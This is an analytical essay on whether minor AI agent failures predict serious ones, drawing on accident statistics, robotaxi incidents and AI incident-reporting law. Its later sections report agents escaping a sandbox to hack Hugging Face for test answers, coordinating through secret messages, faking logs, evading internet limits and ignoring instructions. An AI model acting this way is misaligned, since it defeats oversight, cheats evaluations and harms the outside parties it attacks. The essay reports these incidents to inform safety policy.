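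Nurses also worry about calling these teams unnecessarily, as the title of a study of their experiences, *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, suggests. Barbosa and colleagues think the same fear may explain some of the late calls at their hospital. An agent has no reputation to protect, but if a company complains about every unnecessary question, its agent will probably end up asking fewer necessary ones too.

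A quick acknowledgement doesn't prove that anyone is paying attention. Wang and colleagues describe a fatal crash in which a Tesla's Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. If a system counts a brief touch of the wheel as a response, its log could show prompt acknowledgements from a driver who was no longer supervising the car.

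The equivalent in an office is a clerk who approves a three-page request in one second. A company could record how long each request was open before someone approved it and what share of requests people refused. A refusal rate near zero could mean that people approve requests without checking them, or that the agent rarely makes bad requests. To find out, the company can occasionally insert a request that the clerk ought to refuse, such as a payment to an unknown account, set up so that it cannot go through. If she approves eight out of ten of these, the approval step is giving little protection.

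## Whether minor events predict serious ones

A company that counts its agent's stalls and ignored instructions, and times its escalations, will know how much trouble the agent causes. The idea that these counts also predict disasters is at best half right, so the company can't assume that fewer stalls this month mean a smaller chance of losing a database next month. Safety managers in other industries have relied on much the same idea for most of a century.

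### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931, H. W. Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention, published an estimate that of every 330 industrial accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

To use the ratio to prevent the major injury, Heinrich also had to assume that accidents at all three levels have the same causes and that their severity depends on luck. If so, a factory that removes the causes of the 300 harmless accidents also removes the cause of the serious one.

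*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) compares the four editions of Heinrich's book. The first states that all 330 accidents "have the same cause". The second drops this and calls them "similar", and the third adds that they involve the same person. Heinrich explained none of these changes. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, says the ratio came from more than 5,000 cases. If the ratio held among them, over 4,500 caused no injury, and hardly anyone kept files on such accidents. Nobody has found the data, and Manuele doubts that they ever existed.

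Heinrich's term "major" is also misleading, because it covered any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner. "Minor" injuries were scratches and bruises that needed only first aid. The triangle therefore has no separate level for deaths, although people often quote it as if it did. Wei and Heim's upper estimate of 300 near misses per harmful event is very similar to Heinrich's number, and anyone applying it to catastrophes should be wary for the same reason.

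No single ratio could fit every hazard. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio would give him ten chances in eleven of escaping injury, but the fall would probably kill him. Similarly, an agent that deletes a live database and its backups won't have made 300 harmless deletions first.

### What came before the deaths

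If minor and serious injuries had the same causes, they should fall together. Manuele cites American insurance figures showing that, between 1999 and 2003, claims under $2,000 fell about three times as much as claims of $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as claims above $50,000. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same* reports that the rate of non-fatal injuries in American construction fell between 2010 and 2021, while the death rate levelled off.

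Such trends are hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio. They are weaker evidence about causes, because employers may have become less willing to report minor injuries, while deaths are difficult to hide.

The construction study also compared the causes of 38 accidents: 13 serious or fatal ones, 13 minor ones, and 12 that could have been serious but weren't. A panel of safety experts read accounts with any mention of the outcome removed and judged whether each of seven factors was present. All 13 serious cases lacked an adequate direct control, meaning a safeguard that works even if someone makes a mistake, compared with only one minor case. The work plan was missing, inadequate or ignored in 12 of the serious cases and three of the minor ones. The 12 potentially serious cases looked much like the serious ones. All of them lacked an adequate direct control, and nine had a missing, inadequate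 or ignored plan.

Studying dangerous near misses and worrying less about minor injuries is probably the right lesson, but part of the result is circular. A harmless accident counted as potentially serious only if it involved a lot of energy and no direct control, so every accident in that group lacked direct control by definition. With only a dozen cases in each group, the failure to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none.

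Other evidence is mixed. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* examined 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal, and found that the fatal ones differed from the rest in type and contributing factors. But the construction study also discusses Dutch research by Bellamy, who found that fatal and non-fatal accidents involving the same hazard do share causes, though not in the same proportions. That suggests comparing deletions with deletions and payments with payments, instead of putting every failure into one triangle.

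The largest test comes from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and checked whether events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Even when nobody is hurt, mines must report certain dangerous events, such as unplanned roof falls, hoisting equipment failures, and fires that burn for more than half an hour.

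| Each additional event in the previous year | Odds of a death, no controls | Odds of a death, controlling for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01, no clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01, no clear effect |
| Dangerous event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

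The last column matters more because it adjusts for mine size, and larger mines have more incidents of every kind. After this adjustment, Yorio and Moore found that the roughly 147,000 ordinary injuries did not help to predict deaths, but the 22,140 dangerous events without injury still did. Each additional dangerous event raised the odds of a death by 2 per cent, so ten would raise them by about 22 per cent.

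This is good evidence for reporting near misses that are known to be dangerous, because the harmless events that predicted deaths were ones that regulators had listed for their danger. A list of every occasion when nobody got hurt would probably have been much less useful. The analysis also doesn't control for the type of mine. Nearly half of the mines dug sand and gravel, and roof falls happen underground, so the result may partly show which mines are always dangerous rather than when a particular mine is becoming more dangerous.

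### Why reports rise

Even the right category of event can mislead, because the number of reports also depends on exposure and on the share of events reported. That share combines two chances, since someone or something has to detect an event before anyone can report it:

reports = exposure × event rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

For example, an agent does 100,000 tasks in a month and has a near miss in one task out of 1,000, which makes 100 near misses. Staff notice half of them and report two-fifths of those they notice, so the company receives 20 reports. The next month it receives 40. Any of four changes could explain the increase:

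| What doubled | New value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 200,000 tasks | More harm to expect in total, but the same risk per task |
| Event rate | 2 per 1,000 tasks | The agent has become more dangerous |
| Chance of detection | 100% | The company has a better monitor |
| Chance of reporting | 80% | Staff have become more willing to report |

A manager who sees only the reports can't tell these apart, and two of the four are improvements. The effect can be very large. English acute hospitals sent the national system 66,931 incident reports between 2003 and 2005, but 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013, according to Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* The hospitals almost certainly had not become many times more dangerous.

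A company can separate the four causes by reading random samples of its agent's runs and checking which near misses in those samples had already produced an alert or a report.

### A million tasks without a disaster

Suppose an agent has done a million tasks and nothing serious has ever happened. If the chance of a serious event is p in each task, the chance of getting through n tasks without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

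(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After a million tasks, the bound is three serious events per million, so a company that runs ten million tasks a year could still expect up to 30 serious events a year. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and equally risky. Strictly, the company has to restart the count whenever it installs a new model.

Near misses look like a way to get a better estimate sooner. In the same million tasks, say, the company recorded 200 of them, and it assumes that one near miss in a thousand turns serious:

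200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 serious events per million tasks

This estimate is uncertain for two reasons. An agent with the same underlying rate could easily have had 173 or 230 near misses by chance, and the figure of one in a thousand is a guess.

| Assumed share that turn serious | With 173 near misses | With 200 | With 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
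| 1 in 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.023 |

The expected number of serious events rises by about a third from left to right and falls by a factor of 100 from top to bottom. The company could therefore spend heavily on counting its near misses more accurately and hardly improve the estimate.

The company also cannot check the assumption against its own record. None of the 200 near misses turned serious, so by the same formula the share that do could be as high as 3/200, or one in 67. Multiplying that by 200 near misses per million tasks gives an upper bound of three serious events per million tasks, the same bound the company had before it counted near misses. To show that fewer than one in a thousand turn serious, it would need about 3,000 near misses with none turning serious, which would take 15 million tasks at the present rate.

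Near misses can still show whether risk is rising or falling, but only if the mix of event types stays the same. Suppose 190 of the 200 near misses were duplicate emails, of which one in 100,000 becomes serious, and ten were unauthorised payments, of which one in 50 becomes serious. If the company fixes the email software and halves the duplicates, near misses fall from 200 to 105. The company should still expect about 0.2 serious events per million tasks, because nearly all the risk came from the payments.

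### Hospital reports and death rates

Howell and colleagues tested whether a hospital's reporting rate indicates how safe it is. Using 399,751 reports from English acute hospital trusts in 2011, they calculated each trust's number of reports per 100 admissions and compared it with measures such as staffing, patient satisfaction and mortality. The mortality figure included deaths up to 30 days after discharge and was adjusted for how ill the patients were.

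Reporting had almost no correlation with mortality (−0.01). Even the rate of reported deaths correlated only weakly with mortality (0.16). Reporting was somewhat more clearly linked to staff attitudes. Trusts received more reports if their staff said that management encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and fewer if staff said that management punished the people involved (−0.18). Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

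That advice seems right, but the study doesn't show that incident reports never give warning. With roughly 150 trusts, it rules out a strong link but not a weak one. It also pooled near misses with harmful events, pooled all types of error, and compared different hospitals in a single year. An average over whole hospitals would almost certainly miss a pattern such as a rise in mislabelled blood thinners on one ward before a death from a blood thinner.

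### Hard braking

Evidence from road safety is more encouraging. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) concludes that earlier research generally supports using sudden, strong acceleration or braking as a stand-in for crashes. In *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), Li, Shahane and colleagues tested this for individual stretches of road in California and Virginia. They used anonymised data from Google's Android Auto to calculate how often drivers braked hard on each stretch, and compared these rates with ten years of police crash reports.

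Roads with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile, even after adjusting for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps. One motorway junction near San Francisco, where drivers have about 100 metres to cross each other's paths, had over 80 crashes in ten years. Its hard-braking rate was more than 70 times the average for Californian freeways. Hard braking also occurred on 18 times as many stretches of road as recorded crashes did, so it can identify dangerous places that have had too few crashes to stand out in crash records.

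The study compares hard braking in September 2025 with crashes from the preceding decade, so despite its title, it doesn't show that hard braking precedes crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this timing limits the comparison to things that change slowly, such as the layout of a junction. A city can use it to decide which junction to rebuild, but not to judge whether this month's drivers or software are more dangerous than last month's.

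The strength of the link between hard braking and crashes also varies widely. A road with twice the braking rate has about 17 per cent more crashes in Virginia but only about 1 per cent more in California, assuming the statistical model uses natural logarithms, as is usual. There is no fixed ratio of hard-braking events to crashes here either. The Californian averages imply roughly 600 events per crash on controlled-access highways and 4,000 on local roads.

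NHTSA's investigation of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, is more direct evidence about automated vehicles. NHTSA opened it in December 2022, after Cruise reported three rear-end collisions under the standing order. In each, according to NHTSA, the Cruise car had braked hard in response to another road user approaching quickly. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 7,632 hard-braking events. It found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten reported crashes, or about one for every 763 events. Four of the crashes injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Cruise recalled the software in August 2024.

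Needless braking can clearly cause rear-end collisions. NHTSA evidently accepted this connection, since it closed the case partly because data from Cruise showed that hard braking had become less common after software updates.

But NHTSA learned of the braking from those three collision reports, and without them it might never have asked for the 7,632 events. Since the 2025 amendment to the standing order, companies no longer have to report most minor collisions of this kind. The figure of one in 763 also depends partly on how NHTSA defined an event. It counted every braking above certain thresholds, whether or not the car was right to brake, so a lower threshold would have added thousands of harmless events without making the cars any safer.

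### California's disengagement reports

Under its earlier rules, California required companies testing automated cars to report each year how far the cars had driven, how often their automated mode had been disengaged, and why. A disengagement happened when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over. Miles driven per disengagement looked like a safety score that could serve as a leading indicator of serious events.

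Miles per disengagement, the average distance a self-driving car travels between takeovers by its test driver, is a poor measure of safety because it depends heavily on the drivers. Suppose two companies have test fleets that each drive 100,000 miles and make 20 dangerous errors. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt. They do so 200 times and catch all 20 errors. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. They take over 15 times and miss five errors. The first company has 500 miles per disengagement and the second has more than 6,600, so the more dangerous company scores 13 times better. That company could improve its score further by testing on empty roads.

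The count also gave every disengagement the same weight. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car, which hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. In a yearly total, that shutdown would count the same as a driver taking the wheel out of caution near a school.

Finally, the reports covered only testing, and the California State Assembly notes that companies with a permit for commercial service did not have to file them. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while all companies together logged about nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. The data therefore left out much of the driving that could hurt the public.

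California dropped disengagement reports in April 2026 and now collects immobilisations, hard braking, system failures and miles. A car's own sensors can measure hard braking, so a cautious test driver no longer makes a company look bad on that measure. System failure counts still depend partly on the driver, because a company reports a failure only if a person took over. The new categories are more plausibly connected to crashes than disengagements were, but it will take several years of data to find out whether they predict any. The new counts also can't be compared with the old ones to see whether the cars have improved.

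### Cruise in 2023

On the night of 11 August 2023, as many as ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023) reports that state regulators had approved the expansion of robotaxi services a day earlier. Within about a week, another Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger, and the company agreed to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the street.

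If the blocked streets were a warning that everybody ignored, the events in August and October should have something in common besides the company.

The cars in North Beach stopped because they had lost their wireless connection, which Cruise blamed on limited bandwidth around a large music festival several miles away (Fortune, 2023). In October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), an outside engineering firm found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over.

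*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence in fractions of a second. The car lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, though it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. It stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her some 20 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. A better wireless connection would not have helped, because the car did not wait for remote advice before moving.

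These failures are nearly opposite. In August, the cars failed to clear the lane, while in October a car pulled over when it should have stayed stopped. A company that responded to the August problem by making its cars quicker to pull over could have made the October failure more likely.

The timing is also weak evidence that minor events predict serious ones. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* describes how nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with the company's servers for 90 minutes on 28 June 2022, at least the fourth such outage in two months. Cruise's cars had thus been blocking streets for 15 months before the dragging, so the blockages gave no indication of when a serious event would happen.

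The better argument for a connection is that minor and serious events may both result from a company's poor safety culture. Koopman concludes that Cruise needed fundamental changes to its operating procedures and crisis response as well as its technology. A company that expands while its cars are losing contact with base may well be careless about collision software. This is plausible, but people can blame any two failures at the same company on a bad safety culture after the fact. Showing that blocked streets measure safety culture would require comparing several companies and finding that those with more blockages per mile later had more serious crashes.

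Other events were closer to being precursors. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision and three in an injury. A count of such conflicts might have shown that the cars had trouble around pedestrians.

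Even these don't quite match, because the defect for which Cruise recalled its software was the attempt to pull over after a collision. A true near miss would have been an earlier, milder collision after which a car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was, but with nobody underneath. NHTSA gives no figure for those. They would have been very hard to spot, since a car that promptly clears the road after a bump appears to be working correctly.

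The response to the August incidents was still defensible. Blocking a fire engine is bad in itself, and with half as many cars on the road, Cruise could expect about half as many crashes of every kind, whatever caused them.

### Which categories can give warning

Li and colleagues cite two principles for deciding whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes: the two should have similar causal mechanisms, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. A measure that is supposed to give warning over time has to meet a few more conditions. A category deserves to be called a leading indicator if:

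1. its events could have become serious by a known route, with only one or two things going differently;
2. its rate rises before serious events become more common, not at the same time or afterwards;
3. exposure is known, and the chances of detection and reporting are stable or at least measured;
4. its events are common enough to reveal a change in time to act on it;
5. it has predicted serious events in data that nobody used to choose it.

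**Stalls** mostly fail the first condition. NHTSA also reviewed Cruise's immobilised cars and found that none had led to a crash or an injury. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. opens safety probe into autonomous driving system in GM's Cruise* reports that when NHTSA opened the investigation, it said the braking and the immobilisations "appear to be distinct". The risk depended on where the car was and whether other drivers could see it. A stopped car can still lead to deaths, as in the two fatal crashes with stationary Teslas that Popa describes. Stalls on fast roads or railway tracks may therefore be worth tracking separately, but the total number of stalls measures inconvenience. So does the number of most software stalls, including the endless invoice check in the payment case.

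**Blocked work** is a better predictor if the work is urgent. A robotaxi that holds up an ambulance for six minutes and one that holds it up for 40 may have the same fault, and the harm depends on who is in the ambulance. The number of blocked emergency vehicles per million miles would meet the first condition easily and the third with some effort, but in a small fleet these events may be too rare to meet the fourth. Locked spreadsheets would be common enough to meet the fourth, but counting them would not help predict anything worse unless somebody urgently needed what was in them.

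**Ignored instructions** are the most promising category for predicting serious events with software agents, provided that a company counts violations of each type of limit separately. An agent that deletes a test file against orders could delete something valuable if it had different access. Amazon had at least one similar disruption in the months before the Kiro outage. The visa applications are a weaker example, because one harmless event preceded other harmless ones. Nobody has yet shown that a rising rate of ignored instructions precedes serious harm.

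**Slow escalation**, unlike the other three, affects how many near misses turn serious more than how many occur. In the million-task example, suppose staff become slower to respond and the share that turns serious doubles from one in 1,000 to one in 500. The risk has doubled, but the company will still record about 200 near misses and notice nothing. Tracking the share of alerts that staff answer in time could reveal the change. The hospital studies give some support for this, although the clearest link with deaths was for delays that involved breathing problems. Tracking response times would not help against a failure as fast as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

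All four still have to meet the fifth condition. The mining study is a good model for a test, which would count each type of event per thousand tasks at many companies in one year and check which counts predict serious events at the same companies the next year, after adjusting for what the agents do and how much access they have. Even with 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year, Yorio and Moore could barely detect the effect of a single dangerous event.

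## Who has to report and what makes people do it

American mines have to report certain dangerous events even when nobody is hurt, so researchers could test which mining accidents predict deaths. Companies that develop or use software agents have no such duty. The American and European laws now in force apply only to developers of the most powerful models, and their reporting thresholds are so high that when a developer's agents broke into another company in July 2026, the incident did not clearly meet them.

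### The breach of Hugging Face

Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could hack. The company turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents exploited an unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own agents.

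OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, it limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well it had responded.

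### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

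The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, so it is the only one that covers near misses. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

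At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". That judgement is easier to defend on some of the three conditions than on others.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators' report on the faked logs, published in late August after the hearing, makes the deception condition look much easier to meet.

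The law's wording excludes only a test designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside this exclusion, although KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. It is also the least sensible condition to put in a reporting rule. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to give officials the information they need to judge the risk, so the law shouldn't require a company to establish the risk before it has to report.

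New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, so they will produce faster reports of the same few events. According to Fischer and Presta, no agent's escape has clearly met that definition.

California may lower its threshold for reporting incidents. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider incident reporting and letting the state order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. These are proposals, and the announcement does not specify whether near misses would count.

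### The EU's serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers can meet the Act's duties for such models by signing a code of practice or by complying with its three chapters in another way.

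The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition includes harm caused "indirectly", so it is wider than the US standing order on vehicle crashes. On the wording alone, a patient's death in a delayed ambulance could count, although vehicles have their own EU rules. The definition is much narrower for disruptions of critical infrastructure, which must be "irreversible". Amazon's 13-hour outage ended, so it would not have qualified as a disruption even if the service had been critical infrastructure. The definition also excludes events that lead to no harm.

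Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU AI Act. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably leaves it out, because the breach caused none of the listed harms. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

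OpenAI told the AI Office anyway. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

A separate reporting duty in Article 73 will apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticizes the draft guidance for this duty because it assumes one agent, one occurrence and a simple chain of cause and effect. Many nuisance events that together do serious damage would be hard to report under such a rule, because no single event would reach the threshold.

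### The White House's planned process

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer writes that it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. "Other incidents" is vague, so how the requirement affects minor events will depend on definitions the task force hasn't settled yet.

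The voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published that month is more specific. Besides control incidents, it defines a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a firewall stops an agent from leaving its sandbox, that would presumably count. However, the guidance covers only the training and evaluation of advanced agents, so it doesn't apply to deployed agents, such as one working in an accounts department.

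| | Stall | Ignored instruction | Near miss | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | No | Only with deception or severe consequences | Only with deception that shows catastrophic risk | No, according to the state |
| **New York and Illinois, from 2027** | No | As in California | As in California | Doubtful |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Only if it leads to serious harm | Only if it leads to serious harm | No | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
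| **White House process** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Almost certainly |
| **Federal guidance (voluntary)** | No | Yes, if it significantly undermines controls | Yes | Yes |

The company in the payment case would have no duty to report under any of these rules. It uses an agent but did not develop the model, and it lost no money. Even if the thief had got the £80,000, the loss would have been far too small to require a report in California, and probably too small in the EU.

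### GovAI's diagnosis

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports such incidents, investigates them independently, or uses them to make other companies' systems safer. The public learned of the summer's incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies, and the companies the agents had attacked.

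GovAI makes seven proposals. Two would widen what developers must report, to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Three concern evidence: independent investigations of more serious events, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and rules on which data a developer must keep. Another is to try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly. The last is to require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

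A lower harm threshold and an explicit rule that internal tests count would have settled the Hugging Face case. Adding near misses would not have been enough, because the agents actually broke into another company and harmed it. Better attribution would also have helped, since Hugging Face spent at least five days not knowing whose agents had attacked it.

The near-miss proposal matters more for earlier events. If agents had tried to leave the sandbox in May and failed, a duty to report failed attempts could have revealed the problem before July. But that duty would require a definition of "near miss" that two companies would apply in the same way, and the OECD's experts gave up on finding one. Arnold and Llerena instead suggest asking whether an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. This test describes what officials want to know well, but a compliance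 officer would find it hard to apply because they would have to guess what officials already understand.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has had a solution to part of this problem since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and punishes violations, wanted them to report their own mistakes. They were understandably reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA pays NASA to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

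1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Nobody has to send one. The reporter's name and contact details are on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report. They pass accidents and crimes to the authorities, because the system does not cover them.
3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading runway sign, NASA alerts people who can fix it without identifying the reporter.
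4. The analysts may call the reporter with questions.
5. They remove identifying details and return the strip, stamped with the date. NASA keeps no record of who sent the report.
6. The anonymous version goes into a public database, and NASA publishes lessons from it.

The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years. The person must also have sent the report within ten days, which the stamped strip proves.

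This gives pilots a selfish reason to report promptly. A nurse who reports a wrong tablet helps future patients but usually gets nothing in return, which may be part of why hospitals hear about so few of their errors.

Shrishak (2023) proposed copying aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach for reporting AI near misses, arguing that learning how someone prevented one serious incident helps to avoid the next.

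The proposal is attractive, but AI lacks two things that make NASA's system work. The first is a licence, which a pilot fears losing and the FAA can promise not to take away. An engineer at an AI company has no licence, and the penalties and lawsuits fall on the employer. To have the same effect, a reporting system for AI would have to protect the employer from some legal consequences and the engineer from the employer.

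The other difficulty is keeping reporters anonymous. A report of a missed altitude could have come from almost any of many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies could have written a report about 700 agents attacking a model platform. Confidential reporting should therefore work better for the companies that use agents than for those that develop the models, because a report like the clerk's on the Friday payments could have come from any of thousands of accounts departments.

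### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices. NASA's system and California's law differ on nearly all of them:

| Choice | Options | NASA's system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy goal** | Learning or accountability | Learning | Both |
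| **Who reports to whom** | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments | Aviation staff to NASA | Mainly developers to the Office of Emergency Services |
| **Type of incident** | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| **How far the risk went** | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Everything short of an accident | Mostly harm |
| **Enforcement** | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
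| **Anonymity** | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous | The state knows the company |
| **After the report** | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | California is still deciding how to sort reports |

A reporting system's goal matters most, because it constrains the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. Companies won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, but if the agency promises never to punish them, it can't hold them to account. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems.

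SB 53 tries to combine learning from incidents with penalties for not reporting them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. Monitor Daily's *Who's Monitoring the Monster?* notes that a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. The penalty does not apply to the incident itself, so it conflicts less with the learning goal than it seems to. Even so, a report may alert the state to other violations, such as a company's failure to follow its own safety framework.

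The reports that SB 53 does require contain little to learn from. According to Arnold and Llerena, existing state laws require not much more than the date and a brief summary, which wouldn't explain how the agents got out of the sandbox.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several groups, because each knows different things. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation staff. In a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, air traffic employees supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7 per cent. The FAA received reports of an estimated 91 per cent of such collisions, a far higher share than any known for AI agents. However, wildlife collisions are easier to notice than agent errors such as a changed account number.

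### Reports from outsiders

People outside a company can report its agents' failures even if the company doesn't want them to. In California, since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which has to inform the DMV. The notice covers events that involve no crash, and it doesn't depend on the company noticing the mistake. But an officer has to be present and able to identify a violation. A car that hesitates for ten minutes at a junction may hold up a bus without clearly breaking any rule. The number of notices will also depend partly on where the police patrol.

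Software agents have no equivalent of the traffic police, but website owners can check their own records. Willison (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and related sites, as saying that it investigated and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents. Researchers can also search public data. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found that agents had used a web security service to get around limits on their internet access. They traced this activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest previously reported incidents, and found three attempts to hack public data providers.

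Outsiders often can't tell whose agent they have found. *Incident Investigations*, a series by Transluce, the research group behind that study, describes agents that searched old newspapers and whose model and operator are both unknown. Another entry describes a near miss that became public only because somebody went looking. Agents tried to get past registration and bot checks during benchmark tests, with no confirmed success.

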